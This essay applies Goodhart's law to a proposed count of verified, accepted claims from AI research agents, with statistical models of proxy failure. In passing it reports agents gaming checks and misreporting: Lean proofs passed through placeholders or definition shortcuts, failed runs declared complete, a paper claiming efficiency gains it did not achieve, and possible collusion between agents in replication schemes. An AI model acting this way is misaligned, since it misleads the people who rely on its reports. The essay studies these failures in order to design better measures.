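# Goodhart's law and research metrics that AI systems can read

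## Why research by AI agents needs a measure of success

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The economist Charles Goodhart made it about monetary policy in 1975, and others have since applied it to schools, hospitals, police forces and counts of scientific papers. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can produce research results faster than people can check them, so anyone who pays for, publishes or builds on that work needs a way to tell how much of it is good. An obvious measure is the number of results that pass an independent check and that other researchers then accept. Goodhart's law gives reason to doubt that this number would still show how much of the work is good once AI systems worked to raise it.

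An AI research agent is a language model that runs in a loop with access to tools to carry out research, from question to written result. A chatbot stops after answering a query, whereas an agent, as Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes it, receives a goal, breaks it into steps, queries databases, writes and runs code, starts other agents to work in parallel, and corrects some of its own errors. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, had spent most of a decade working out how a family of superbugs spreads antibiotic resistance when he put the problem to Co-Scientist, one of Google DeepMind's agents. Within two days it returned five ranked explanations, and the top one matched his unpublished answer.

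Penadés could recognise the right answer because he had already done the work, but usually nobody has. When Gary Peltz at Stanford University asked the same agent for existing drugs that might treat liver scarring, it suggested three, and it took tests on live human liver cells to show that two of them worked. According to Google DeepMind, agents have made ideas easy to produce, but validation is still slow because someone has to make the catalyst or grow the cells. Even in mathematics, where a computer can check some proofs, Thang Luong, a researcher at the company, expects "proof indigestion". Google builds these agents and has an interest in presenting them as prolific, so it helps that the fullest account of the backlog comes from outside the company.

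### An experiment and its backlog

In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave groups of ordinary coding agents a research area and told them to make progress and not stop. They supplied papers, software and computing tools, but no scientific ideas, and they corrected no results. The areas ranged from a single topic in quantum algorithms for optimisation to a whole field, such as mixed-integer nonlinear programming (optimisation problems in which some variables must be whole numbers), and the agents chose the problems within them. The prompt required an agent with no memory of the work to review every result, and the procedure called for the strongest check the field allows: a formal proof for a mathematical statement, and a rerun or a separate computation for a numerical one.

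Most runs used Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which were among the most capable models on public sale in September 2026. Everything ran on one machine, on subscriptions that cost 800 dollars a month. Within a few weeks the agents had produced material for 45 potential papers in five areas of optimisation and physical science. They had also proposed 8 programmes of laboratory experiments in catalysis, which nobody has yet carried out. Only 22 of the 45 papers are complete drafts; another 9 share one long summary document, and 14 exist only as notes. Most of the claimed advances are routine, such as a sharper bound or an exact algorithm for a special case, though those in a few drafts would settle published conjectures if correct.

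Gusev and Bernal Neira assume that one person would need three working days to judge whether each of the 53 items is correct, new and useful. Checking them all would then take about 160 working days, or more than seven months of full-time work. They did not measure the three-day figure, and they think it is more likely too low than too high for a paper-length draft. Even at one day per item, the review would take about two and a half months, and the agents would have kept working in the meantime.

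The quality of the output is harder to state. The two researchers have checked only part of it, and found no major scientific error there. Some results have proofs in Lean, a proof assistant that checks every step by computer, but nobody has confirmed that the formal statements match what the drafts claim. The researchers judge most of the material to be solid work of ordinary importance, but they say this judgement rests on reading, not measurement. They also chose areas close to their own work and their department's, so the case is weak evidence about, for instance, field biology. Although they are competent and ran the agents themselves, they cannot say how many of the 45 papers are good.

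### Papers, scores and benchmarks

Familiar measures, such as the number of papers, do not help much. Gusev and Bernal Neira estimate that a typical researcher in these fields publishes a few papers a year, so by that count one AI system did several years of work in a few weeks. Hardly anyone would accept that conclusion. A paper used to be informative partly because it took months to produce and its author had checked it first, but neither condition holds when an agent writes the draft.

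Reviewers' scores are an imperfect measure too, even though they come from somebody who has read the work. In controlled trials, human reviewers found only between a quarter and a third of the errors or weaknesses that experimenters had inserted into manuscripts, and reviewers of the same manuscript agree only weakly. Verdicts on AI research also vary with the set-up, even when the underlying model is the same. In one study that Gusev and Bernal Neira cite, experts rejected both papers by an agent built on the model Claude Opus 4.8. In another, human reviewers judged papers by Google's ScientistTwo, a system that uses the same model for its coding and experiments, to be on a par with accepted conference papers. This is not a controlled comparison, because the tasks differed and ScientistTwo's builders ran their own evaluation.

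Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, have a different weakness, which is that they become less informative as models approach the maximum score. When FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, appeared in November 2024, the best models solved fewer than 2 per cent of it. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 98 per cent on a later, revised set. Benchmark tasks also come with the problem already chosen and often with a program that scores the answer, but the Purdue runs had neither. An agent's own report of success is also unreliable. On a benchmark of 97 scientific workflows, three quarters of the failed runs in one widely used agent program ended with a message that the work was complete.

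The obvious fix is to count claims that pass checking instead of documents. A claim here is one statement of a result that someone can check separately from the paper it appears in. A verifier is whatever checks the claim: a proof checker, a rerun of the code, an experiment, another model or a person. The claim count is roughly the number of an agent's claims that verifiers have independently confirmed and a research community has then accepted. Gusev and Bernal Neira's recommendations lead towards this count, though they do not propose it. They want agents' work to reach readers as separate claims, each with its checks and a note of what remains unchecked. They also want experts to re-examine random samples of what agent reviewers have accepted and publish the error rate.

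A measure of success is appealing because many of an AI system's outputs may be wrong. In a partly automated screening of 700 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, an AI system flagged 212 candidate solutions. Graders checked 200 of them and found 63 correct and 13 meaningful. A count of outputs would have exaggerated the number of correct solutions more than threefold. Institutional pressure also encourages measurement. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026), drawing on the sociology of audit, notes that organisations under pressure to account for themselves favour formal indicators because they are legible and defensible, and that these indicators can then displace the purpose they served.

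One episode from the Purdue runs shows how much such a count depends on the verifier. The agents built a pipeline that computes lower bounds for optimisation problems and produces certificates for a separate program to check. They first reported certified bounds for 269 of 289 benchmark models. A later audit, also by agents, found that the checker had accepted steps it should have rejected. Rechecking the old records left 188 certified bounds, and a new campaign raised the figure to 203. None of the bounds turned out to be false, but some of their justifications were, and the original count was 81 too high. As far as the account goes, this was an ordinary mistake, but the worry with a claim count is that an agent with something to gain from such a gap might exploit it.

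### Goodhart, Strathern and Campbell

A claim count is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for a goal that is hard to measure. Proxies can mislead even when nobody is trying to raise them. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) describes a study of which entries in a medical record best predict a stroke. Accidental injuries and colonoscopies were among the top predictors. The data recorded strokes as billing codes, which depend on who sees a doctor and gets tested, so the model had largely identified people who use a lot of health care.

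A measure becomes a target when someone rewards, trains or selects people or systems for raising it. This invites gaming, which means raising the measure without advancing the goal behind it, whether or not anyone means to deceive. Thomas and Uminsky report that after England's health service set targets for emergency department waiting times in the 2000s, some hospitals cancelled scheduled operations to free staff, made patients wait in queues of ambulances, or put stretchers in hallways and called them beds. According to official figures, 90 per cent of patients were seen in under four hours, but in a survey of the patients, 69 per cent said they were seen in that time.

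Goodhart came to his law after a statistical relation he had estimated broke down. In his memoir *Whither Now?* (1997), he recalls estimating for the Bank of England, around 1970, how much money the public would want to hold at given incomes and interest rates. The relation looked stable, and the Bank used his work as one argument for lifting direct controls on lending in 1971. The Bank preferred to gauge monetary conditions mainly by £M3, a broad measure of money that includes interest-bearing deposits. Within a couple of years the relation had broken down for £M3, though it held for M1, a narrower measure. Banks now competed so hard for large deposits that some borrowers could arguably profit by depositing the money they had borrowed, which increased £M3. Critics blamed loose monetary policy. Goodhart agrees that policy was too weak, but he attributes much of the breakdown to the change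 in the rules. He had also noticed that in most developed countries the relation failed worst for whichever measure the central bank had picked as its preferred indicator.

Goodhart turned this into what he calls "a jocular footnote" for a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in 1975. In the wording that Steele (1999) quotes in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse" when somebody leans on it as a means of control. Goodhart later dropped the qualifier and wrote that the regularity "will collapse". Steele adds that a regularity can be real and still depend on the institutions in place when the data were collected.

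Goodhart's law is false if read as a universal law. *A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart's Law)*, from Unintended Consequences, includes an objection from the economist Noah Smith, who notes that hand-washing was associated with less disease both before and after governments required it of food workers. A measure can therefore stay useful after it becomes a target. Whether the claim count would do so depends on what links it to good research, and the different kinds of Goodhart failure are different ways that link can break.

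The best-known wording of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in *Improving Ratings*, a 1997 article on audit in British universities, that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Thomas and Uminsky quote her wording. Strathern had examinations in mind. The more everyone expects a good result, the less the result distinguishes one student from another. Her version doesn't mention central banks or statistics and applies to any measure, which explains its wide use but also makes it easier to overstate.

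The psychologist Donald Campbell had independently reached a similar view, and he said more about the damage. He presented an early version of his paper in May 1974, and it appeared as *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (Campbell, 1976), later reprinted in a journal (Campbell, 2011). The more people use a quantitative social indicator for decisions, he wrote, the stronger the pressure to corrupt the indicator becomes, and the more likely its use is to "distort and corrupt" the activity it should monitor. He was describing separate harms to the indicator and to the activity it measures. His clearest case is a teaching experiment in Texarkana that paid outside contractors according to how much each pupil's test score rose. The contractors taught the answers to items on the final test. When challenged, they replied that the agreed goal was, by definition, a higher score on that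 test. Campbell thought such tests could be valuable indicators under ordinary teaching but lost this value once the scores became the goal.

The h-index is an example from science. It is the largest number *h* such that an author has *h* papers with at least *h* citations each. *Evaluation of software impact designed for biomedical research* (2023) reports that as the index grew popular, the number of co-authors, the number of citations per paper and the share of citations that authors gave to themselves all rose. *Over-Optimization of Academic Publishing Metrics* (2018) also found more self-citation, but citation in general rose too, so this is weaker evidence. Neither paper shows that the h-index caused these changes, and larger teams may have other explanations. But an author can raise the index in all these ways without doing better science.

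With AI, the pressure can start earlier. Training a deep-learning model means adjusting its parameters to reduce a cost function, a number that typically includes how badly the model performs. As Thomas and Uminsky observe, a measure is therefore the target by definition. If developers trained research agents to raise their claim counts, or kept only the agents that scored best, the count would be under pressure from the start. The agents might also be able to read it. A measure is readable if the evaluated system can see or infer its rule, code or criteria, much as the Texarkana contractors knew the test items.

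Even an honest count of results would not measure whether anyone understands them. Gusev and Bernal Neira point out that researchers who spent months on a result had to understand it to get it, so a signature on a paper implied some grasp of its contents. When agents do the research, a signature no longer implies this. Understanding a result here means being able to explain why it holds, say what would change it, and use and contest it. Gusev and Bernal Neira think a result can be judged correct, new and useful without settling whether the model that found it understands anything, but they also expect that there will be results a field should not build on until a person has understood them.

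Two questions remain. What happens to the claim count when agents can read it and are optimising it? And can anyone instead measure understanding in a way that is auditable and that agents cannot game? Auditable means that someone who trusts neither the system nor its developer could recalculate the result and challenge it.

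## What counts as an independently verified, accepted claim

Written out, the claim count is a short sum. For each claim *c* that an agent makes, let *v*(*c*) be 1 if an independent verifier has confirmed it and 0 if not, and let *a*(*c*) be 1 if a research community has accepted it and 0 if not. The count is

*N* = Σ *v*(*c*) × *a*(*c*),

where the sum runs over all the agent's claims. A claim adds one if it passes both tests and nothing otherwise. The arithmetic is easy, but somebody has to decide what goes on the list of claims and what earns each 1. Reasonable people could decide these things differently and get very different totals.

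### One result or ten claims

Counting claims leaves out much of what a paper contains, such as the motivation, hopes for future applications and remarks that a method looks promising, because no check could confirm them. But the definition of a claim leaves open how big one should be.

Suppose an agent finds that a coating makes a catalyst yield more product at five temperatures in each of two solvents. It could report this as one claim or as ten, one for each combination of temperature and solvent. All ten would be true, and a laboratory could check each separately. The experiments and the knowledge gained are the same either way, but reporting ten claims makes *N* ten times as large.

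Refusing to count anything that follows from claims already counted would not reliably prevent this, because the total would depend on the order in which the agent reported its claims. The rule would exclude the ten specific claims if the agent reported the general one first, but if it reported the ten first, the rule would exclude only the general claim and leave a total of ten. The rule is also far too strict for mathematics, where every theorem follows from the axioms. It would have to exclude only what follows *easily*, and mathematicians can disagree about that.

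In the inventory of the Purdue runs that Gusev and Bernal Neira published, one draft on convex relaxations restates the main results of two other drafts, and another claims to resolve three published conjectures at once. The inventory groups related results when they could stand as one paper, which is sensible but still a judgement about size.

The choice of unit can reverse a ranking. *Vero* (2026) tests whether agents can build whole software repositories with formal proofs that the code meets its specifications. The two weakest set-ups were the cheapest per specification passed, at about 50 cents each, but the most capable set-up was the cheapest per completed repository, by a factor of two to four. The paper attaches a caveat to the source of its cost figures. The ranking reverses because weak agents pass many easy specifications and then stall, so a claim count with small units would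 favour them.

### What a check establishes

Requiring verification excludes claims that are merely asserted, but it doesn't specify what the verifier must examine. A claim can pass one reasonable check and fail another.

*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) examined 135 papers that nine agents had written on fifteen open research problems. A language model judge had passed only 21 of them on integrity. The researchers then traced 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were misattributed rather than invented. They appeared in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, metric or run. An automatic test that checked only whether a number appeared anywhere in the files therefore accepted between 87 and 95 per cent of the misattributed numbers.

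Their own program checks whether the surrounding text points to the right source. Human annotators agreed with it on 78 of the 85 numbers it certified. The program is cautious, and most of the numbers it declined to certify were also traceable, 57 per cent in one sample and 72 per cent in another. So a 0 for *v*(*c*) may only mean that the verifier could not confirm the claim. A 1 establishes only that the recorded run produced the number, and the experiment could still be unsound. The verdicts also depend heavily on the judge. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a second judge, built on another company's model, regrade 30 of the papers, it passed twice as many as the first.

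Some kinds of check are much stronger than others. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, ranks them in eight tiers by soundness (whether passing the check entails that the claim is true) and by how hard it is for an agent to pass without being right.

| Tier | What does the checking | Where it is typical | What a pass leaves open |
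|---|---|---|---|
| I | A proof assistant | Theorem proving | Whether the formal statement matches the intended one |
| II | Tests that run the code | Coding agents | Behaviour on inputs outside the tests |
| III | A physical instrument or simulator | Automated laboratories | Why the result occurred |
| IV | Cited sources | Literature reports | Whether the conclusion follows from the sources |
| V | A proxy score or a trained verifier | Automated research loops | Whether the score still tracks the truth on unfamiliar cases |
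| VI | Human experts | Work shared by people and AI | Errors the expert cannot observe |
| VII | Agreement among agents, or their logs | Groups of agents | Mistakes the agents share |
| VIII | A model's own opinion | Language models as judges | Nearly everything |

Human experts rank sixth because an agent can mislead them, even though they may be able to judge questions that no test can answer. The ranking therefore does not show which check matters most. Many claims about importance or mechanism cannot be checked by any method ranked above sixth.

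Ding and colleagues also stress that the tiers apply to single claims, not whole systems. When an agent runs a telescope, the follow-up observation may confirm its decision about where to point, while nothing checks its interpretation of a spectrum. They think a common failing in this literature is that the unchecked claim seems more credible because it appears beside a well-checked one. The claim count would avoid this only if someone separated the two claims before counting.

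*From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a task from an evaluation of the AI Scientist, a 2024 system that writes complete machine-learning papers. The system had to reduce the computation used in training while maintaining accuracy. Accuracy rose, but so did the computation, and the system's paper still claimed improved training efficiency. A verifier could confirm every measurement in such a paper and still have no reason to accept its main claim.

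### The limits of a proof checker

Even at the top tier, a proof can pass without proving what the author meant to prove. In Lean, the author writes the statement as code, along with definitions of its terms and any assumptions, and then supplies a proof. The checker confirms that each step follows from the rules of logic. It cannot check that the code matches the sentence in the paper, because its only input is the code.

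Suppose somebody proves that every stable network has some useful property, but defines "stable" so strictly that no network qualifies. The theorem is true because it has no exceptions, and Lean will accept the proof even though the theorem applies to no actual network. Gusev and Bernal Neira report a real case from kinetic theory, the study of how gas particles move and collide. Lean accepted a statement about a class of functions, and a human reviewer then noticed that the class contained only the zero function.

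Agents also take shortcuts in proofs. In one audit that the two researchers cite, 19 of 44 proofs that Lean had compiled used a placeholder that makes Lean assume the result. This is fairly easy to catch, because Lean can list every assumption a proof uses. Another group of agents passed 34 of 71 tasks by using a shortcut in a definition. The list of assumptions doesn't show this kind of shortcut, because it changes the meaning of the statement and leaves the proof valid.

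Somebody therefore has to compare the formal statement with the claim. This takes much less work than checking the proof, because statements are usually far shorter, but it requires judgement. If a model both translates the claim and makes the comparison, Ding and colleagues would put that step in tier V or VIII, even if the proof itself is in tier I.

### 269, 188 or 203

The certified bounds from the Purdue runs are a good test case because their total changed a lot while the results hardly changed. In a minimisation problem, a lower bound is a number that no solution can go below. The models came from MINLPLib, a public library of test problems, and the first count was 269 of 289.

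The audit found two faults in the checking. Some steps in the certificates are valid only if the variables stay within a certain range or a function curves the right way, and the checker had not enforced those conditions. Some inferences that should have been exact were also off by up to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. According to Gusev and Bernal Neira, the agents repaired the pipeline, replayed every record and withdrew their earlier claim. This left 188 bounds, 30 per cent fewer than the first count. The later figure of 203 came from a new run under uniform conditions, so it reflects new work as well as the correction.

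Whether the first count was wrong by 81 depends on what counts as a claim, which the word "verified" does not settle. If each claim was that a given number is a lower bound for a given model, the count may not have been wrong, because nobody has shown any of the bounds to be false. If each claim was that a certificate *proves* the bound, 81 claims failed. The stricter reading seems right to me for the draft, which is about bounds that other people can check, but an engineer who only wants to use the numbers might reasonably prefer the looser one.

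The 81 also failed together because they had all passed through the same checker, so anyone who had treated the original 269 as separate successes would have been much too confident in the total. All 203 bounds in the final draft belong to one potential paper, so the same work could add either 1 or 203 to a claim count.

### Independence and acceptance

A verifier is independent to the extent that it would not repeat the agent's mistakes and has nothing to gain from a particular verdict. This definition excludes an agent's report on itself, but it does not specify how much the agent and verifier may have in common, and some of what they have in common is hard to notice.

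*Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) gives an example in which an assistant searched an archive for documents dated 1920 and answered that there were exactly 20. There were 4,772, but the search tool had listed only the first 20. When the tool's output included a line about the missing documents, all three verifiers that read the output rejected the answer. Without that line, the output appears to support the answer, so a verifier that sees only the output has no grounds to reject it. Rasheed and colleagues raise the same problem with reviewer agents, which often work from the evidence the writing agent collected and so can only confirm that the paper agrees with that evidence. A verifier that runs its own search has a better chance of catching such errors, though models trained on similar data still tend to make similar errors.

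A more independent replication can be harder to interpret. In *A Society of Researchers*, Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone (2026) run a system of about ten thousand agents organised into laboratories that compete for computing time. One laboratory found a small gain from building a language model out of a smaller trained one instead of starting from scratch. Another rebuilt the whole training pipeline and included the computing used to train the small model in the larger model's total. It also reassembled the training text, so its baseline was well off the first laboratory's and it could compare results only with its own control. It reported an advantage more than twice as large, equivalent to about 30 per cent less computing for the same quality. That supports the claim that the method helps, but not the original estimate of how much. Rerunning the first laboratory's code would probably have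 produced a closer match, but it would have been a weaker test of the idea.

Several other laboratories in the system tested whether the method still has a net benefit once the small model's training is included, and they did not all agree. Asaria and colleagues describe the current position as a split, and nobody outside the system has reviewed the papers. It is not obvious what *a*(*c*) should be here, because the community consists of agents and is still undecided.

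The definition includes acceptance because verification cannot exclude claims that are correct but trivial or already known. When Erdős problems were screened, for instance, few of the correct solutions were meaningful. But "accepted" could refer to publication, citation or use in later work, and these can happen years apart. Acceptance also depends on what people have read. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a system that selected 77 results from about 6,500 candidate problems. Experts reviewed fifteen, and one of those later turned out to be already known. A community that calls a result new can only mean that nobody found it in the literature they could reach.

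A claim can also be accepted for years before anyone finds a gap in its proof. The generalised quantum Stein's lemma, a result in quantum information theory, appeared in 2010, and other researchers used it widely. Thirteen years later somebody found a gap in the proof. Lean has now checked a new proof. Any value of *N* needs a date, because a count taken in 2015 would have included the lemma on the basis of a faulty proof, and a count taken just after the gap was found would have had to remove it, although the lemma was true all along.

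### The case for adding up

Adding up accepted claims treats them as equal, so the disproof of a published conjecture counts as 1, and so does a lower bound for one test problem. The total also ignores failures. An agent that gets 100 of 110 claims accepted has the same count as one that gets 100 of 10,000 accepted, although the second gave its reviewers far more to reject. Weights could correct the first problem and penalties the second, but someone would have to choose their values.

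I still think there is a strong case for the count. Good writing doesn't raise it, which matters when a language model can make almost any result sound plausible. An unsupported claim adds nothing to the count, however prominent it is, while a sound lemma is included even if the rest of the paper is bad. Publication counts have neither property, and researchers can split papers as easily as agents can split claims. A reviewer's overall score mixes correctness with presentation in proportions that even the reviewer may not know.

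The count can also be corrected. Someone who distrusts the total can repeat the checks on the listed claims and arrive at another number. This happened with the certified bounds. The agents had kept the old records, so the audit could identify which 81 had failed. A disagreement over an expert's impression of 269 results would have been much harder to settle.

Outsiders can recompute a count only if developers release enough material. Of the 24 working systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83 per cent had released code, but only 38 per cent had released the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run. Even a perfect recount wouldn't show whether anybody understands the results. Both problems are reasons to demand better records and to report other measures beside the count, but neither makes the number of papers or a judge's general impression a better measure.

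### Related measures

No single proposal seems to have introduced the claim count, but there are several closely related measures. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) defines cost per verified success as total cost divided by the number of verified successes, and suggests it for buyers comparing suppliers. Including the cost of verification is useful because an agent that is cheap to run may be expensive to check. Asaria and colleagues plan to report results per dollar of computing when they compare their system with less organised groups of agents.

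*rTaste* (2026) already reports figures of this kind for agents that propose early-stage experiments, which other agents then carry out. For every 100 dollars, single agents produced 13 experiments that were sound, valuable and new, and teams produced 11. A team running on GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest model at making proposals, did as well per dollar as GPT-6.1 Sol when experiments didn't have to be new, but produced only about half as many when they did. Auditors judged 18 per cent of the experiments unsound when an agent built on Claude Opus 5.5 implemented them, and 3 per cent when one built on GPT-6.1 Sol did, so a proposing agent's score may partly reflect which agent ran its experiments.

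Another option is to report the proportion of claims that are verified. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), which tests AI-written investment reports, uses one model to extract the claims and another to check each of them on the web. It reports separately the proportion of claims it could verify, the proportion it could not verify, and the proportion whose cited sources do not contain the claim. An agent that makes 10,000 claims to get 100 verified would score poorly on such a rate. But a rate rewards caution, since an agent that states only what everybody knows can approach 100 per cent. Reporting the count and the rate together would reveal both behaviours.

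In *MACC*, Oyama, Sakurai and Kashima (2026) propose a competition that rewards verification directly. Agents from different organisations would work on the same data and post their models, settings and results to a shared record. If one agent reproduced another's result under the same conditions, both would receive a reward. Researchers normally gain little from replication, so this would give agents a reason to replicate results and to document their own work well enough for others to repeat it. MACC is so far a proposal without experimental results.

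The shared reward also means that the agent checking a result gains when the check succeeds. Oyama and colleagues list collusion between the original agent and the one reproducing its work among the possible attacks, along with the mass submission of fabricated results. In the system that Asaria and colleagues run, by contrast, agents called skeptics apply for computing time to replicate or refute a result and receive it before anyone knows the answer. They never exchange messages with the agents whose work they check, and the system records a failed replication as a contribution. A skeptic therefore loses no funding by finding that a claim is wrong, though its reputation could still suffer if the record counts only positive results as successes.

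## How optimisation separates the count from its goal

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four reasons a measure can fail as a target. In its set-up, a regulator wants to advance a goal but can observe only a proxy, so the regulator sets a threshold on the proxy and keeps whatever scores above it. A Goodhart effect occurs when this optimisation collapses the statistical relationship between proxy and goal. When the proxy is a claim count, the regulator might be a developer who keeps the agents with the highest counts, or a funder who pays for them, and the goal is research that is true and worth having.

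### Selecting for luck

Selecting for a proxy also selects for the difference between the proxy and the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant call this regressional Goodhart and model it as

*M* = *V* + *ε*,

where *M* is the measure, *V* is the true value and *ε* is normally distributed noise. An agent with a very high count probably does good work, but it has probably also had some luck. The checker may have missed more of its errors than usual, or it may have worked on topics where one result splits easily into many claims.

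The model also gives the size of the luck. Suppose *V* and *ε* are independent and normal with mean zero, so that each is a distance from the average agent, and let their variances be σ*V*² and σ*ε*². The variance of *M* is then σ*V*² + σ*ε*², and the covariance of *V* with *M* is σ*V*². Now write *V* = *bM* + *R*, where *b* is a constant and *R* is the remainder. The covariance of *R* with *M* is σ*V*² − *b*(σ*V*² + σ*ε*²), which is zero if

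*b* = σ*V*² / (σ*V*² + σ*ε*²).

For jointly normal variables, zero covariance implies independence. Knowing *M* therefore leaves the expected value of *R* at zero, and

E[*V* | *M* = *m*] = *m* · σ*V*² / (σ*V*² + σ*ε*²).

If true value and noise both have a standard deviation of 10 claims, an agent whose count is 40 above average is, on average, only 20 above average in true value. If the noise has a standard deviation of 5 instead, the agent is on average 32 above average in true value. These figures assume normal distributions, which can only approximate counts because counts are whole numbers.

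Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove the same formula for variables with any mean, and show that it holds approximately for noise of another shape if the noise stays within a narrow range. They point out that the fraction is always positive. If nothing else goes wrong, a higher count therefore means a higher expected value, so the developer should still pick the agent with the highest count but expect less of it than the count suggests. *Embedded Agency* (2019) says this form of Goodhart seems the easiest to beat, because Bayesian reasoning corrects the estimate. Manheim and Garrabrant call it unavoidable, because every inexact measure has some error. Both views can be right, because the correction removes the overestimate but the agent with the highest count may still not be the best one.

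*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the original law does not seem to have been about the regressional case, and that including it would make the definition very broad. The objection is fair, because Goodhart's money relation broke down, whereas here the relation between *M* and *V* is the same before and after the selection, and the only error is in how the regulator interprets a high score.

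### When large errors are common

The reassuring part of this result depends on large errors being very rare, as they are under a normal distribution. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of a value above *x* falls more slowly than any exponential as *x* grows. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso note in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that when two independent heavy-tailed quantities have a large sum, it is usually because one is enormous rather than because both are fairly large. If only the error is heavy-tailed, an extreme score almost always comes from an extreme error and gives almost no information about the true value.

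Kwa and colleagues prove that, when the error is independent of the true value, the effect of selecting above a threshold depends on how heavy the error's tail is. If it is sufficiently heavier than the true value's tail, the expected true value of whatever passes falls back to the average with no selection as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is light enough and the true value has no upper limit, that expected value grows without limit.

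Heavy-tailed errors can even reverse the ranking among the top scorers, so that those with lower true values score higher on average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, explain this for errors that follow a power law, with a density proportional to *x*^−*β*. The average of all errors above *x* is then *x*(*β* − 1)/(*β* − 2), which for *β* = 3.5 is two thirds more than *x*. Suppose an agent's score is its true value plus an error, and it needs a score of at least 100 to pass. Agents with a true value of 40 need an error of at least 60, and those that pass have an average error of 100 and an average score of 140. Agents with a true value of 10 need an error of at least 90. Far fewer of them may pass, but those that do have an average error of 150 and an average score of 160.

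El-Mhamdi and Hoang calculate that, for a bounded goal, stricter selection first raises the expected goal and then sharply lowers it to the unselected average. They also derive a rough limit on how strict selection should be when errors are heavy-tailed. With a correlation of 0.9 between measure and goal, keeping less than about the top 49 per cent of candidates is unsafe. Keeping only the top 1 per cent would need a correlation of 0.99995. With normal errors, selection can be very strict before the correlation among the selected candidates disappears.

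The errors in a claim count could be light-tailed or heavy-tailed. If a verifier makes occasional, unrelated mistakes, their total is close to normally distributed. But a fault in a shared checker can pass a whole family of claims at once, as happened with the 81 unsupported certificates in the Purdue runs, and an agent that finds such a fault may keep producing claims of that kind. A few agents would then have enormous errors. Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, which are trained to predict the answers people prefer. On 16,000 texts written by a chat model, the larger one's scores looked roughly normal. This is encouraging for reward models, but it may not hold for checkers of research claims, and Kwa and colleagues warn that future sources of reward could have heavy-tailed errors.

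### Ten times as many claims

In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes the proxy to values where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen. The learned relationship may be an approximation that is accurate only near the original data, or the relationship itself may change at the extreme, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds beyond its design limit. *Embedded Agency* likens regressional Goodhart to interpolation and extremal Goodhart to extrapolation, and considers the extremal kind harder to anticipate because the change is sharp.

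A claim count can reach such a region just by growing. Suppose an agent produces 1,000 candidate claims, of which 100 are true. The verifier passes 90 per cent of true claims and 2 per cent of false ones, and the research community accepts whatever passes. The count is then 108, made up of 90 true claims and 18 false ones, so about 17 per cent of the accepted claims are false.

The developer then adds 9,000 weaker candidates, of which 1 per cent are true. This adds 81 true claims and about 178 false ones to the accepted total. The count rises to about 367, but about 53 per cent of the accepted claims are now wrong, up from about 17 per cent in the first batch. The error rate rises even though the verifier is as good as before and the agent has not tried to fool it.

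The reason is that the share of accepted claims that are right depends on the candidates as well as the verifier. If a fraction *p* of candidates are true, and the verifier passes true claims with probability *τ* and false ones with probability *f*, the share is

*τp* / (*τp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) derives this as the ceiling on how often a system can submit a correct answer when it draws many candidates for a task and picks one that the verifier accepts. Drawing more candidates of the same quality cannot raise the ceiling. In the example, *p* falls from 10 to 1.9 per cent, so the verifier's false acceptance rate would have to fall from 2 to about 0.35 per cent to keep the share of wrong claims at 17 per cent.

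The false acceptance rate can change with the agent. Iyengar found that, on three sets of programming tasks, tests accepted a larger share of the wrong answers when they came from more capable models. A rate estimated on last year's agents may therefore be too low for this year's. But a more capable agent also makes fewer wrong claims, so the share of its accepted claims that are wrong can still fall.

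The example also assumes that somebody checks all 10,000 candidates. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* models what happens when nobody can. It defines verification pressure as the number of claims times the cost of decisive evidence for each, divided by the community's capacity to produce such evidence. If the pressure is 1 or less, reviewers can check everything. Above 1, they check only a fraction *q*, which is 1 divided by the pressure, and judge the rest by cheaper signals. The correlation between a submission's score and its scientific value is then

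*ρ* = 1 / √(1 + (1 − *q*)²*r*),

where *r* is the variance of the error in the cheap signals divided by the variance of the true value. With *r* = 4, doubling the pressure from 1 to 2 lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.71. The formula is somewhat optimistic, because it treats every score as a blend of a real check and a cheap judgement. If half the submissions received a real check and the others did not, (1 − *q*)² would become 1 − *q*, and the correlation would be 0.58.

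Gao and colleagues observed an extremal failure in an experiment. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used a large reward model as the goal and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. They then generated many answers to each question and kept the one that a small model scored highest, or trained a language model to raise the small model's score. As the selection became stronger, the large model's score rose at first and then fell. When they kept the best of *n* answers, the large model's score followed the curve

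*d*(*α* − *βd*),

where *d* measures how far the selected answers have moved from the language model's original behaviour. It therefore peaks at *d* = *α*/2*β*. Regressional Goodhart with well-behaved noise cannot produce a fall, so Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to extremal Goodhart. Selection had found answers unlike any the small model had met in training.

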